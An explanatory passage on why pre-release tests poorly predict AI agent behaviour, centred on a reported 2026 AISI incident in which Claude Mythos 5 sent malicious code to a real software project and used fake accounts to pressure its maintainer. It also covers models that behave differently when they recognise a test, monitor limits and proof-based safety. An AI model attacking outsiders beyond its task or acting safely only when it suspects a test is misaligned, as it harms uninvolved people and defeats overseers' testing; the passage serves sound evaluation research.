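The gap between testing and use is harder to close for agents, because their surroundings are part of the input. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet. Their task was to retrieve data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to the company's model Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 of the 122 runs.

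In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI then replayed the situation with simulated tools. During a long task, the software periodically replaces the model's record of its work with a summary. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. In a separate experiment, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the rules.

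After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. With an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. At that rate, an evaluator who made five runs would have a 53% chance of seeing no attack.

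So the model's answers about the situation did not reliably predict its behaviour. A test made up of questions covers a different part of the input region from one made up of tasks, and a model that passes one may fail the other. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people, though for three of them the mismatch between answers and behaviour largely disappeared when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

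To see whether this was specific to one situation, Järviniemi and colleagues had an automated system write 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, then ran eight models on them with the usual blocks on hacking switched off.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
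| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |

The two zeros support different conclusions. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked difficult, so it might attack where the attack is easier. For Opus 5.5, 300 independent clean runs would put the unsafe share below 1%, but these were 100 scenarios run three times each. If we count only the scenarios, the bound is about 3%, and it applies only to challenges that the system that wrote these scenarios would write.

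### When a model can recognise the test

Opus 5.5's clean record is also hard to interpret. The newer Anthropic models mentioned much more often than Mythos 5 that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model reliably acts as intended. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting the test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

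Suppose a model never attacks when it classifies a run as a test, and attacks 10% of the time otherwise. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests, it attacks in 0.1% of them, and there is a 74% chance that 300 test runs will contain no attacks. If it misclassifies 1% of real tasks as tests, it attacks in 9.9% of real tasks, which is 99 times the rate in testing. More test runs of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the rate in testing, but would not reveal the higher rate in use.

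A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may do things it would not do to real people. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, which they were. Its 32% result is therefore hard to interpret, although the attacks still broke the rules of the task.

A model's belief that nothing is real is a weak reason to dismiss what it did. In the July incident, Mythos 5 believed that a real person was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use, where the work was real. They recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated.

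Replaying real conversations reduces the problem, since the prompts come from real users. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as rarely in the replays as in actual traffic. For agents, the tools have to be convincing as well.

### What pre-release tests support

Developers publish their test results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has sections on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, on safeguards, and on the company's own use of the models before release.

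OpenAI's safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as the comparison model, Sol. Such testing can support a comparison between two models on one distribution of tasks. Even if none of 54,000 independent tasks had been flagged, the model could still behave unsafely on one in 18,000 such tasks.

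AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the opposite result on a different distribution, with Astra carrying out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Both findings can be correct, since Astra may behave better on everyday programming and worse on a hacking challenge where the permitted routes have failed. A developer who quotes only one result gives an incomplete picture of the model.

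In Astra's system card, OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what the tests can show. It has also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers use Astra with tools. Monitoring can catch a violation at an input nobody tested, but only if the monitor recognises the violation, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

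### Proposals for proved bounds

Some researchers want to replace this kind of evidence with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be absolute or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

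In the notation used for reactors, the world model takes the place of C, and the specification takes the place of the acceptance limits V. Both are much harder to get right for an agent than for a reactor. An engineer can write "no hotter than 2200 °F" and measure the temperature. To rule out what Mythos 5 did, a specification would need a rule such as "never send malicious code to anyone outside the exercise". Somebody must then define "malicious" in terms that a program can check, and the world model must correctly record who is outside the exercise, which the agent in the July incident got wrong.

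A missing fact in the world model can make a valid proof useless. Anthropic's four earlier incidents happened because a testing company had misconfigured its environment, so Claude was told that it had no internet access when it did. A valid proof based on a world model without the internet would not have applied to the real network. Such an omission can easily get through a test, as the missing wall did in Aguilar Martín's experiments.

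Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of a violation is at most 10⁻⁹ if the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important. Without further information, the overall bound is about 1%, and a stronger proof would not improve it.

Dalrymple and co-authors answer the objection that nobody can model the world by arguing that the world model need not be complete. It has to cover the effects relevant to the specification, and where details are uncertain it can include more outcomes than could actually occur. For example, an engineer who doesn't know how a maintainer would respond to a message can include every possible response. They also allow for several world models, or a probability distribution over them, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on a single description being right.

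The reply works best when the specification is narrow. "No data leaves the test network" requires no definition of harm or theory of how people behave, and a proof of it would concern the network's hardware and software, which are far simpler than a language model. A network that met this specification would have prevented the attack in July whatever prompt the agent had received. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did at the time. According to Anthropic, AISI has since ended that practice.

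The verifier could check each action that the language model proposes and block those it can't prove acceptable, like the monitors that Rueß and Burton discuss. It then wouldn't have to analyse the model itself, which helps because leading language models are far larger than any network in the 2026 verification competition.

Confining an agent to a sealed network limits what it can do. It can't, for example, answer a customer's email or submit a legitimate fix to a software project. For an agent that has to do these things, the specification must distinguish a helpful message from a manipulative one, and a bound on the amount of data leaving the network doesn't do that.
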